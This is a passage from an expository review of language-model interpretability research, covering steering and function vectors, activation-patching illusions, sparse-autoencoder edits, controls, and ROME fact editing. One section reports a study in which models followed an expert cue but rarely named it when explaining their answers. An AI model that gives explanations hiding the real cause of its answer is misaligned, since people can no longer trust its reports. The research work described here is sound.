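Shih and colleagues then looked for the path from the edited sign to the next one. In the quaternion version, ablating a single attention connection in layer 22, from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next sign, removed 94% of the model's preference for the edited state. In the other version, ablating any single connection removed at most 24%, but ablating four together removed about 69%. Beyond showing that a direction has an effect, these results locate a stored value and some of the connections that later computation uses to read it. They don't explain how the model combines the sign with the move.

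The same study includes a case where a probe can read a variable that the model does not use. Even in the original model, before any fine-tuning, a probe can read the current sign from the edited token with perfect accuracy, because the sign is the token at that position. Yet the edit leaves both the original model and a model that Shih and colleagues fine-tuned only on final answers at chance. This contrast is less striking because the two models had hardly any computation for an edit to redirect. In the quaternion version, probes could recover the next sign from them with an accuracy of only 54% and 52%.

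### Function Vectors

An ordinary steering vector might also work by changing a state like this one. Shih and colleagues tested the idea with Function Vectors, a method that Eric Todd and colleagues published in 2024. A researcher finds the attention heads whose outputs most improve the model's answers when copied into prompts where it would otherwise fail. She then averages those heads' outputs over many prompts where the model succeeds and adds the average as a steering vector.

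On 64% of new prompts in the quaternion task, a Function Vector made from five heads produced the sign that the edited state implies, compared with 80% for the state edit. The two methods changed the model's internal state more differently than their answers might suggest. The Function Vector was 2.19 times as long as the state edit, and the median cosine similarity between them was 0.254, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Only about 6% to 13% of the Function Vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace.

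These figures show less separation between the Function Vector and the state edit than they seem to. Two random vectors in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.254 is far more overlap than chance would produce. Because the Function Vector is also 2.19 times as long as the state edit, its component along the edit is about 56% of the edit's length (2.19 × 0.254). A single dimension was enough for the state edit's full effect in this version of the task, so that component might produce much of the Function Vector's effect. Removing the component and steering again would show whether it does. Shih and colleagues claim only that the Function Vector does not write directly to the state they had found. They accept that later layers may convert it into such a write, or that the model may also hold the state elsewhere.

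Two language tasks allowed a cleaner comparison. Qwen2.5-7B changed verbs from present to past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B translated English words into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten examples, such as "dog" with "perro", and then a new word. In a shuffled version, the same answers appeared beside the wrong words, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Steering can restore the right answer on the shuffled prompt, and the steered activation can then be compared with the one the model reaches naturally on the matching correct prompt.

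Shih and colleagues measured how much each change raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. As their reference, they replaced the last token's activation with its natural value at the chosen layer and at every later layer. This replacement produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts in both models, and its effect counts as 1 in the table.

| Change at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
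|---|---|---|
| Natural activation at the chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Natural activation at the chosen layer only | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function Vector at its usual strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function Vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Function Vector for another task, same length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the natural size, they had almost no effect, like a small addition to the third entry of the toy model. In Llama the direction clearly mattered, since no other direction of the same length had a comparable effect. In Qwen, a vector for a different task did at least as well as the right one, which a researcher who tested only the right vector could not have noticed.

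In these two cases, therefore, steering succeeded without recreating the natural activation at that layer. This conclusion is limited, partly because of where the vectors were added. The heads that supplied them are in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, but Shih and colleagues added the vectors after layers 7 and 8, where they had found that steering worked well. The heads have not yet run at that point, so the natural activation there probably contains little of what they contribute. Repeating the comparison just after the heads would be a harder test of the claim that steering and natural activations differ.

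Shih and colleagues also tested whether the model soon turns the added vector into its own task state. They added the vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted it late in the network, from about layer 22 in Qwen and layer 18 in Llama. The effect therefore seems to depend on the added vector itself until those layers, though the experiment does not show what later layers do with the vector.

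They list several other limits. They studied one task and one layer in each model, and chose both because steering worked there. Qwen and Llama were tested on different tasks, at different layers and with different steering strengths, so the difference in specificity may have little to do with the models themselves. They replaced only the last token's activation, so the model could still use the activations from the shuffled examples at earlier tokens. The task state may be spread over several tokens, or form later. The state-editing experiments used models trained to write an explicit record in a small artificial task.

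### Adding a direction and taking it away

Shih and colleagues compared steering with natural activations, but they did not remove the steering direction from ordinary runs. Li, Chen and colleagues did both in *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026), for a direction that separates good outcomes from bad ones. Other researchers had proposed earlier that year that training on mazes gives language models a "functional welfare axis", and Li and colleagues wanted to know what such a direction represents.

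In Li and colleagues' task, a language model walks through a maze described in text, choosing north, east, south or west for 15 moves. One kind of tile adds 15 points and another subtracts 15. A wind eventually carries the model onto one of these tiles, whatever move it chooses. In some runs, the model is told three steps earlier which kind it will be. This message changes what the model knows but not what happens, so the researchers could compare pairs of runs that were otherwise identical. They computed the direction as a difference in means between good and bad outcomes after the wind.

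In Li and colleagues' main model, Qwen3-4B, a bad announcement changed about 41% of the moves before the wind, and a good one about 24%. A bad announcement also shifted the activations along the good–bad direction. Adding a shift of the same size to runs without an announcement changed 3.8% of moves, and equal shifts along eight other directions each changed at most 1%. Unlike the Function Vectors, the good–bad direction can therefore steer the model even with a shift only as large as a bad announcement produces. At six times that size, it changed about 50% of moves, while random directions changed 3% to 4%.

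If the announcement affected the moves mainly through this direction, removing the direction should make good and bad news lead to more similar moves. The moves became only slightly more similar. Runs with good news and runs with bad news differed on 31.3% of moves without any intervention, 30.3% after Li and colleagues removed the direction at layer 24, and 31.4% after they removed a random direction. Removing the direction did change 8.2% of individual moves, compared with about 0.5% for a random direction.

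Li and colleagues removed the direction only at the token where the model chooses its move. The announcement was still in the text, so other layers could get the information from it again. They repeated the test at layers 18, 22 and 24 together, comparing the probabilities of the four moves after good news with those after bad news. The distance between the two sets fell from 0.239 to 0.235, a drop that chance could easily explain. This is better evidence against dependence, but it still covers only three layers at one token. Another model, Gemma-3-4B, seemed to depend somewhat on its own good–bad direction, since removing the part that the announcement had caused lowered the share of differing moves from about 51% to 45%.

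Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on mazes by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to increase the reward it receives. After training, removing the direction at three layers reduced the distance between good and bad news by 19.3%, compared with 1.8% before. Adding the direction at its natural size became less effective, changing only 1.0% of moves. The model depended more on the direction but was harder to steer with it, so neither property can serve as a measure of the other.

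The trained model chose its moves more decisively, which probably explains why a small push changed fewer of them. The reduction in the announcement's effect grew in absolute terms, from 0.004 to 0.022. It grew even more as a percentage, because the announcement had less effect on the trained model to begin with. Li and colleagues made this comparison on a single training run and warn that another run might give different results. The trained model also visited different parts of the maze.

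The direction's label may be wrong even when the model depends on the direction. Li and colleagues reasoned that if the direction measures how good an outcome is, it should give the same reading for the same outcome, however the model learned of that outcome. It passed one such test, in which a direction fitted on runs reporting the result as "+15" or "−15" worked nearly as well when a sentence reported the points in words.

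Earlier announcements did make a difference. A direction fitted on announced runs ranked a good outcome above a bad one 83% of the time when tested on announced runs, but 58% of the time on unannounced ones, where chance is 50%. In both cases, the model had just read the same score report. Li and colleagues also took finished transcripts of runs without a score report and swapped only the good and bad announcements. One turn after the wind, this slightly reversed the average difference between good and bad outcomes.

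After the maze training, the direction also contributed much more to predicting the remaining reward, with its share of the variance explained by the full prediction rising from about 3% to 38%. The influence of the earlier announcement weakened but did not disappear. Li and colleagues conclude that the direction is related to value but does not simply measure the value of the outcome. They add that the result is less of a problem if valence is taken to include expectation.

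### When steering fails or reverses

Steering often has little effect, or the opposite of the intended one. In 2024 Tan and colleagues reported that its success varied greatly between behaviours, that it hardly changed some of them, and that steering vectors often worked worse when the prompts changed. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the reasons in Llama 2-7B-Chat. He used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and computed each vector from 250 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair showing the behaviour and the other not.

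On average, the vectors made the intended answers more likely, but they had the opposite effect on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets, and for some sets the average effect was close to zero or negative.

Braun found two properties of the training activations that predicted steering success. One was how closely the difference within each pair matched the direction of the steering vector, which is the average of those differences. If two pairs differ by (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), and both differences point almost the same way as it does. If they differ by (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), and both point in a very different direction from it. All four differences are equally long, but averaging cancels most of the length in the second case. In Braun's most steerable sets, the individual differences were typically about twice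 as long as their average, compared with more than four times as long in the least steerable sets.

The other predictor was how well the two groups of activations separated along the steering direction. In the less steerable sets, the groups overlapped heavily. Braun found that classifiers using other directions could still separate them, but he tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations he had used to fit them. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points, whatever their labels, so this result is weak evidence for another case of a readable behaviour that is hard to steer.

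Braun also computed vectors from seven styles of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no style was clearly better than the others, and steering still had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29% and 43% of questions. He concludes that a single direction is too simple a description of some behaviours. His evidence is consistent with this, but it is correlational and comes from one model. A set of questions might also combine several behaviours, each of which a single direction could describe well.

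Steering can therefore fail even when the model naturally depends on the variable. Suppose the toy model's output depended only on min(x, 3), where x is the head's sentiment score. On the "loved" prompt, x is already 3, so increasing it would do nothing, while removing it would eliminate the whole preference for "wonderful". Steering may also fail because the right direction was applied too weakly or in the wrong layer. A failure is evidence against a claimed representation when the claim predicted that steering would succeed under those conditions.

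Reversals, where a steering vector makes the intended answer less likely, are harder to explain away. They show that later layers do respond to the vector, but not in the way you would expect from its label. If a vector has this reversed effect on half of the questions, its positive effect on the other half is poor evidence that it is the model's code for that behaviour. The claim may still hold for a narrower set of questions, but a researcher would have to identify that set before looking at the results.

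Sometimes only the label is wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Another language model had labelled the features from texts on which they were active. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active, as hoped, on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying it also changed the drink the model named as its favourite from a margarita to coffee.

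A feature in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee" but was also active on the word "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Steering correctly showed that the label was misleading, since the feature appears to respond to the letters "coff". Someone who had tested the feature only on sentences about drinks would probably have accepted the label.

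The evidence is less clear for a feature labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms". Steering with it at a low strength changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer. The feature might stand for something broader than tennis, or steering might have made baseball just unlikely enough for the model to name the next most likely sport. Ronge and colleagues say they chose such examples to caution against generalising from successful demonstrations. Their cases show that a convincing label can be wrong, but they say their sample is not representative, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

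## Effects produced by the intervention itself

An intervention can have exactly the effect that a researcher predicted and still work through a route that the unmodified model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. To patch a direction v of length 1 from prompt A into prompt B, they compute

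h_B ← h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

This gives B's activation the value that A's has along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y. The x coordinate tracks sentiment, with a value of 1 on "loved" prompts and −1 on "hated" ones, but no later component reads it. The y coordinate would push the model towards "wonderful", but it is 0 on every prompt. The model gets the sentiment from somewhere else. Now patch from a "loved" prompt, (1, 0), into a "hated" one, (−1, 0), along v = (1, 1)/√2. The values along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so the patched activation is

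(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

| Patch from "loved" into "hated" | Activation | Push towards "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| x only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| y only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Makelov and colleagues call a direction like x causally disconnected and one like y dormant. The difference between the prompts along x determines how far the patch moves the activation along v, and because v points partly along y, the patch also changes y. If v is at an angle α to the x axis, y changes by 2 cos α sin α, which is largest at 45°. The effect depends on sentiment, since patching from another "hated" prompt changes nothing. A researcher who saw only these results could easily conclude that v is the model's code for sentiment.

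### An inactive pathway in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, at the layer 8 MLP. The S-inhibition heads, which mark the name to ignore mainly by its position, come before this MLP, and the name movers come after it. Wang and colleagues had found that the MLP itself contributes little. It has 3,072 neurons, but its output matrix maps their activations to only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the MLP's output. These dimensions form the matrix's null space, and any direction in it is causally disconnected.

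The researchers used distributed alignment search, a method that runs gradient descent to find a direction along which patching makes the model answer as if the names had appeared in the other prompt's order. They applied it to the MLP's neuron activations and to the residual stream after layer 8, then tested the candidate directions on new names and sentence templates. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction of more than 100% means that the average preference reversed.

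| What the patch replaces | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: direction from the search | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: direction from the search | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: same direction without the part that name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
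| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its null-space part, even though that part cannot affect the output by itself. Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The null-space part had a length of about 0.65 and the rest about 0.75, close to the equal split that the 45° result predicts.

The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the same tests. The S-inhibition heads write to it, and its cosine similarity with the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. GPT-2 therefore appears to use only the residual-stream direction, although the same search method found both directions.

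Makelov and colleagues also ran the search on a copy of the MLP with random weights, adding the change in the copy's output to the real MLP's output. The direction they found had an even larger effect than the original one. They conclude that the effect has more to do with the layer's position in the model than with what the layer has learned, since random weights contain nothing learned about names.

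### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method, accept the algebra but reject the term "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary along null-space directions too, so a direction can have a large null-space part and still faithfully describe the network.

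They illustrate the point with a tiny network from Makelov and colleagues. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues treat the third value as carrying the signal. Patching it from x = 5 into x = 1 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a mixture of the disconnected first value and the dormant second one, gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5.

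Wu and colleagues applied the null-space test to the third value. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that part alone raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full change. The test therefore rejects the direction that was supposed to be correct. By the same calculation, the supposedly illusory direction keeps two fifths of its effect.

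This calculation leaves the remaining part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, and say that this would make the loss even larger. That appears to be a mistake, because patching along the rescaled part, (0, 2, 1)/√5, gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, which is the full change. Both directions have the same rescaled part, so both pass. The test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling, because only one combination of the hidden values affects the output. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

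The tiny network has a more basic problem as an example of an illusion. With different axes for the hidden values, the "illusory" direction carries the signal and the "correct" one becomes a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies its input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues concede that their labels are artificial in this case. For GPT-2 they rely on the boundaries between components, because attention heads and MLP layers seem to do different jobs and an explanation that mixes their activations would be less principled.

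Even with those boundaries, someone could say that the MLP contains two real signals that cancel. In the two-coordinate example, the activation (−1, 0) is the sum of (−½, −½) and (−½, ½). The first part lies along the patched direction and lowers y, while the second raises y by the same amount. The patch turns (−½, −½) into (½, ½), so both parts now raise y.

Makelov and colleagues consider the cancelling explanation unlikely because their argument implies that such a direction exists in almost every MLP layer between two communicating components, including layers with random weights. It would be surprising if all those layers contained two meaningful signals that happened to cancel, though the explanation could still be true of a particular layer.

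Wu and colleagues' other objections vary in strength. They treat a direction that changes 4.2% of answers as a failed search, because their own successful cases reach around 85%. They also point out that a model whose preference falls from 50.5% to 50.25% would show a 50% reduction in logit difference. GPT-2's preference was much stronger than that, since its average logit difference of 3.5 makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. A reduction of 46.7% would leave it between six and seven times as likely. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with such an effect could together change the answer.

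Wu and colleagues' reply is more convincing about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, such as one that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions could make a model give one particular answer without working for other facts.

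Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 small and got nearly the same figures. Patching changed the answer as predicted in 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They concluded that the MLP holds almost no information about the order of the names. The two groups therefore agree about this layer and disagree mainly about what a successful patch should show. Wu and colleagues, who work on causal abstraction, consider a dormant pathway real structure if it responds predictably to interventions, and think anyone who only wants to control the model can use it.

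The best evidence about natural dependence comes from patching the whole MLP activation. This gave the layer a state it has on the other prompt, and the answer did not move towards the other name. A null-space component is a reason to run this test, but Wu and colleagues are right that finding one does not settle the question.

### Activations that no prompt produces

The patched activation (0, 1) combines values from two real runs, taking the value along v from the "loved" prompt and the value perpendicular to v from the "hated" one. No prompt produces this combination, because y is always 0. A patch that replaces only part of an activation can therefore produce an unnatural activation even when it copies natural values. In GPT-2, the MLP's output normally differs only slightly between the two name orders along the direction that the name movers respond to. After the patch, the difference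 was large and in the opposite direction.

Sparse autoencoders can add another unnatural change. An autoencoder approximates an activation h by b + Dz, where z lists how active each feature is, D holds the features' directions and b is a constant vector. The approximation leaves an error e = h − (b + Dz). If a researcher changes z to z′ and writes b + Dz′ back into the model, she also deletes e. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe an edit that keeps the error:

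h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Suppose an activation h is (3, 1), the autoencoder reconstructs it as (2.5, 1), and one feature contributes (2, 0). Replacing h with the reconstruction minus that feature gives (0.5, 1). The first entry falls by 2.5, but only 2 of that comes from removing the feature, and the other 0.5 is reconstruction error. Adding the error back gives (1, 1). Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that even this edit may produce an activation outside the model's natural distribution. The controls they list include using replacement values that occur naturally, making edits that should have no effect, and measuring outputs that the edit should leave unchanged.

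An unnatural activation can still affect the output through components the model normally uses. Steering the toy sentiment model at α = 2 raised the head's score on the "hated" prompt from −2 to 8, higher than its score on either unmodified prompt, but this changed the output through the same MLP neuron and logit as an ordinary positive review. The previous section's spare neuron also responded to an unnaturally large value, but it had been inactive on both unmodified prompts. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to check which later components respond and whether they also respond in unmodified runs.

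### Does an explanation use the cause of the answer?

An inactive pathway produces an effect that depends on the concept, but other effects have little to do with the concept and would appear with almost any intervention of the same kind. Eftekharizadeh (2026) built controls for these other effects in *What Would Falsify It?*, a study of how language models explain their own answers.

The study used 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each beginning with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue raised the rate at which models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, from a baseline of about 22%. When asked why they had chosen it, the models attributed the answer to the cue in at most 1.8% of explanations in three of the four models eventually tested, and in 6.4% for Qwen3-8B. Explanations were limited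 to 48 tokens, which may have hidden some mentions of the expert. A closer search found eight mentions that the original count had missed, seven of which the limit had cut short.

These figures show that the cue caused many of the answers, but not whether the model used it again when writing the explanation. It could have ignored the cue and invented a reason, or relied on the cue without naming it. Eftekharizadeh therefore held the answer in the prompt fixed, changed the option the expert had named, and looked for signs of that change in the model's computation as it wrote the explanation.

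Copying activations from the original answer into the explanation run shifted the model's predictions by 0.194, on a scale where changing the cue itself counts as 1. Activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted them almost as much, by 0.189. Eftekharizadeh found that the copying had misaligned the tokens, and corrected this with a neutral sentence of the same length as the cue. The two shifts then differed by −0.0017, with a 95% interval from −0.041 to 0.022. The activations still had an effect, but it did not detectably depend on which option the expert had named.

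The search for the components responsible was also inconclusive. The most important components in the explanation run recovered 1.85 times as much of the effect as random components matched for layer and type, but Eftekharizadeh had required a ratio of at least 2 and a clearer signal than the data showed.

For the main test, Eftekharizadeh estimated a direction for the cue by comparing, for each question, activations at the last token before the answer when the expert named option X and when the expert named option X′. A least-squares fit gave each option letter a vector, so that the difference between two letters' vectors predicted the difference between the activations. These vectors accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation on questions left out of the fit. Eftekharizadeh then either erased the activation's component along the direction from X to X′ or replaced it with its value from the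 X′ run.

| Model | Effect of erasing | Effect of replacing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0000 | −0.0002 | No detectable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.00001 | 0.0001 | Replacement effect detectable but negligible |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0028 | 0.0000 | Erasing has an effect, but so does a scrambled control |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.0006 | 0.0005 | Replacement passes, with unequal edit sizes |

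The largest effect, in Llama-3.2-3B, was 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself. It was larger than the effect of a random direction with a typical geometry for that model's activations, and the interval for the difference excluded zero in all three repetitions. But a direction fitted to scrambled option labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so the result failed the test, which required that share to be below 50% even at the top of its 95% interval. A study with only the random-direction control might have reported that the explanation uses the cue.

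### What each control rules out

A random direction tests whether any push would have the same effect. The test is easy to pass if the direction is drawn uniformly, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions usually overlaps little with anything the model uses. Eftekharizadeh instead drew random directions with the same covariance as the activations, so that they tended to follow the ways real activations vary.

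Scrambling the labels is a stricter test. For every question used in the fit, Eftekharizadeh randomly shuffled the option letters, kept the activations unchanged, and refitted the vectors. The resulting direction uses the same data and calculation as the real one, but its labels no longer track which option the expert named. If it works nearly as well as the real one, the effect may come from the procedure or from general features of the data.

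This control is not perfect either. Shuffling each question separately produced three to four times as many different pairs of letters as the real data contained. The scrambled direction is also a weighted sum of the same activation differences, which the real letters' vectors predict almost completely. It therefore probably lies mostly in the part of activation space that encodes the cue, so erasing it could remove some information about the cue and cause a model that used the cue to fail the test. The result in Llama-3.2-3B undermines the positive claim, but it is weaker evidence that the effect was unspecific.

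A donor with a different cue tests whether the copied content matters or whether any foreign activation would have the same effect. A neutral donor of the same length also rules out effects of misplaced tokens. Generic effects can be large. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from a prompt in which the expert recommends a nonexistent option, and this donor had about ten times the effect of the real one, with no sign that the particular option mattered.

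Researchers also need to measure how much each edit changes the activation. Erasing a direction removes whatever the activation already has along it, so directions of equal length can produce edits of different sizes. From the activation (3, 1), erasing (1, 0) removes 3 and erasing (0, 1) removes 1. In Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled direction's typical edit was 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the real direction's, so a larger edit does not explain why the scrambled direction did so well. The random direction's edit was about 1.9 times the size of the real direction's, but it had less effect.

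| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random direction with the activations' covariance | Any typical direction would have this effect |
| Direction fitted to scrambled labels | The fitting procedure produces the effect whatever the labels |
| Donor with a different cue | Any foreign activation would have this effect |
| Neutral donor of equal length | Misplaced tokens cause the effect |
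| Audit of edit sizes | The real intervention was simply larger |
| Patch of the whole component | The partial patch created its own route |

An inactive pathway could pass every control in this table except the last. In the two-coordinate example, a "loved" donor changes the output and a second "hated" donor does not, so the effect depends on the donor's sentiment. Scrambling the labels would destroy the association the direction relies on, and most random directions would have little effect. These controls can show that an effect is specific to a variable, but the effect can still depend on a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs.

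### The result that passed

Eftekharizadeh tested a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, under the same rules as the others. The cue changed about 30% of its answers, a smaller effect than in the other models. Replacing the value along the cue direction shifted its explanation by 0.00047 (95% interval 0.00020 to 0.00075). This shift was larger than those from the scrambled and random directions in all three repetitions, and it met every criterion set in advance.

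However, the edit along the cue direction was almost three times as large as the scrambled one and about twelve times as large as the random one, which could explain its larger effect. The imbalance arises partly because the size of a replacement is the difference between the two runs along the chosen direction, and the cue direction was fitted to predict that difference. Enlarging the control edits to match would move activations further along the control directions than changing the cue does, perhaps outside their natural range. Erasing produced edits of similar size for all the directions, but erasing the cue direction had no detectable effect.

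The answer in the prompt stayed at X, so changing the expert's choice from X to X′ also changed whether the expert agreed with the model. The explanation may have responded to the disagreement and not to which option the expert named. Eftekharizadeh counts the result as a pass and reports both problems beside it. Even if the effect is genuine, it is about 0.05% as large as the effect of changing the cue.

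For the other three models, Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the cue is "not established". The study edited one token in a single layer, the one where the cue was easiest to decode. In two of the models this was layer 2 or 3, close to the input. The models may use the cue elsewhere when generating the explanation, or in a form that no single direction captures. As with the announcements in the maze experiments, the expert's sentence also remained in the prompt, where later layers could still read it. One would then expect the edit to have a very small effect even if the model relied heavily on the cue. To show that a model does not use the cue in its explanation, a study would have to block these other routes, after first confirming that its test can detect such use where it is known to occur.

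## Editing facts and fine-tuning behaviours

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) argued that if rewriting particular weights in GPT-2 XL lastingly changes the model's answer about a fact, this supports the claim that those weights stored it. Changing weights seems to test a claim about storage more directly than changing activations, but later experiments showed that such edits can succeed in many places, including some where the model does not seem to store the fact.

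### Tracing and editing one fact

GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the activations that matter for this answer. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually stops the model from answering "Seattle". They then restored the clean activation at one token and one layer at a time. The indirect effect of an activation is the rise in the probability of "Seattle" when they restore it.

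Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the MLP contributions at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring those of attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues then repeated the test while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, which suggests that those layers matter because later MLP layers use their output. They inferred that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

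They tested this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a single MLP layer. If k is the vector of neuron activations in that layer, the layer's second weight matrix W turns it into the output Wk. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory, in which k is a key that identifies the subject and Wk is the value that the layer recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they proceed as follows:

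1. Find the key. They run the model on texts that end in "Space Needle" after various random openings, record the neuron activations at the last token, and average them to get k*.
2. Find a new value. They use gradient descent to search for a vector v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A second term in the objective keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
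3. Rewrite the matrix so that it maps k* to v* and disturbs other keys as little as possible:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which keys are common. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by the vector (v* − Wk*) multiplied by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*). Suppose there are only two neurons, k* is (1, 1), and C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the first neuron is usually more active. Then C⁻¹k* is (0.25, 1). The key (1, 1) gets the full change, (1, 0) gets 0.25/1.25 or 20% of it, and (0, 1) gets 80%, so the edit falls mainly on the neuron that other subjects use less.

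Meng and colleagues evaluated ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts. After the edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the true one in 100.0% of cases, and on 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did worse, with 87.9% on paraphrases and 40.4% on similar subjects. When the researchers edited Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described his work with the physician Joseph Lister. Two rival methods also caused the model to describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical scientist, which ROME did not.

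Edits generalised best when made in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, close to where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this match as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

The success on paraphrases shows that later layers can read a property of the subject from this place, but it is much weaker evidence that the original answer, "Seattle", came from there. Step 2 accepts any vector that produces "Paris", and step 3 overwrites whatever the layer wrote before, whether or not it contributed to the old answer. Suppose layer 20 adds 5 to the logit of "Seattle" and layer 6 adds nothing to either city. An edit that makes layer 6 add 9 to the logit of "Paris" will change the answer, even though layer 20 still holds the original fact.

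### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the lost probability came back when they restored a window of five neighbouring MLP layers. They also used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, one at a time, and scored the edit by

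rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, the score should be higher where the tracing effect is stronger.

At layer 6, ROME's default layer in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression over all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, the tracing effect 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and the related method MEMIT make their edits, but edits inside that range worked anyway.

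The 94.7% figure is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Much of the variance probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored edits on paraphrases and on similar subjects, used GPT-2 XL or another dataset, or replaced tracing with zero ablation.

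They also considered that inserting a false fact might be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so they tried four other kinds. Their example is the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

| Edit | Input | What the edit does |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original edit) | Normal | Raises the probability of "Sweden" |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Raises the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy |
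| Fact erasure | Normal | Lowers the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Raises the probability of "Spain" |
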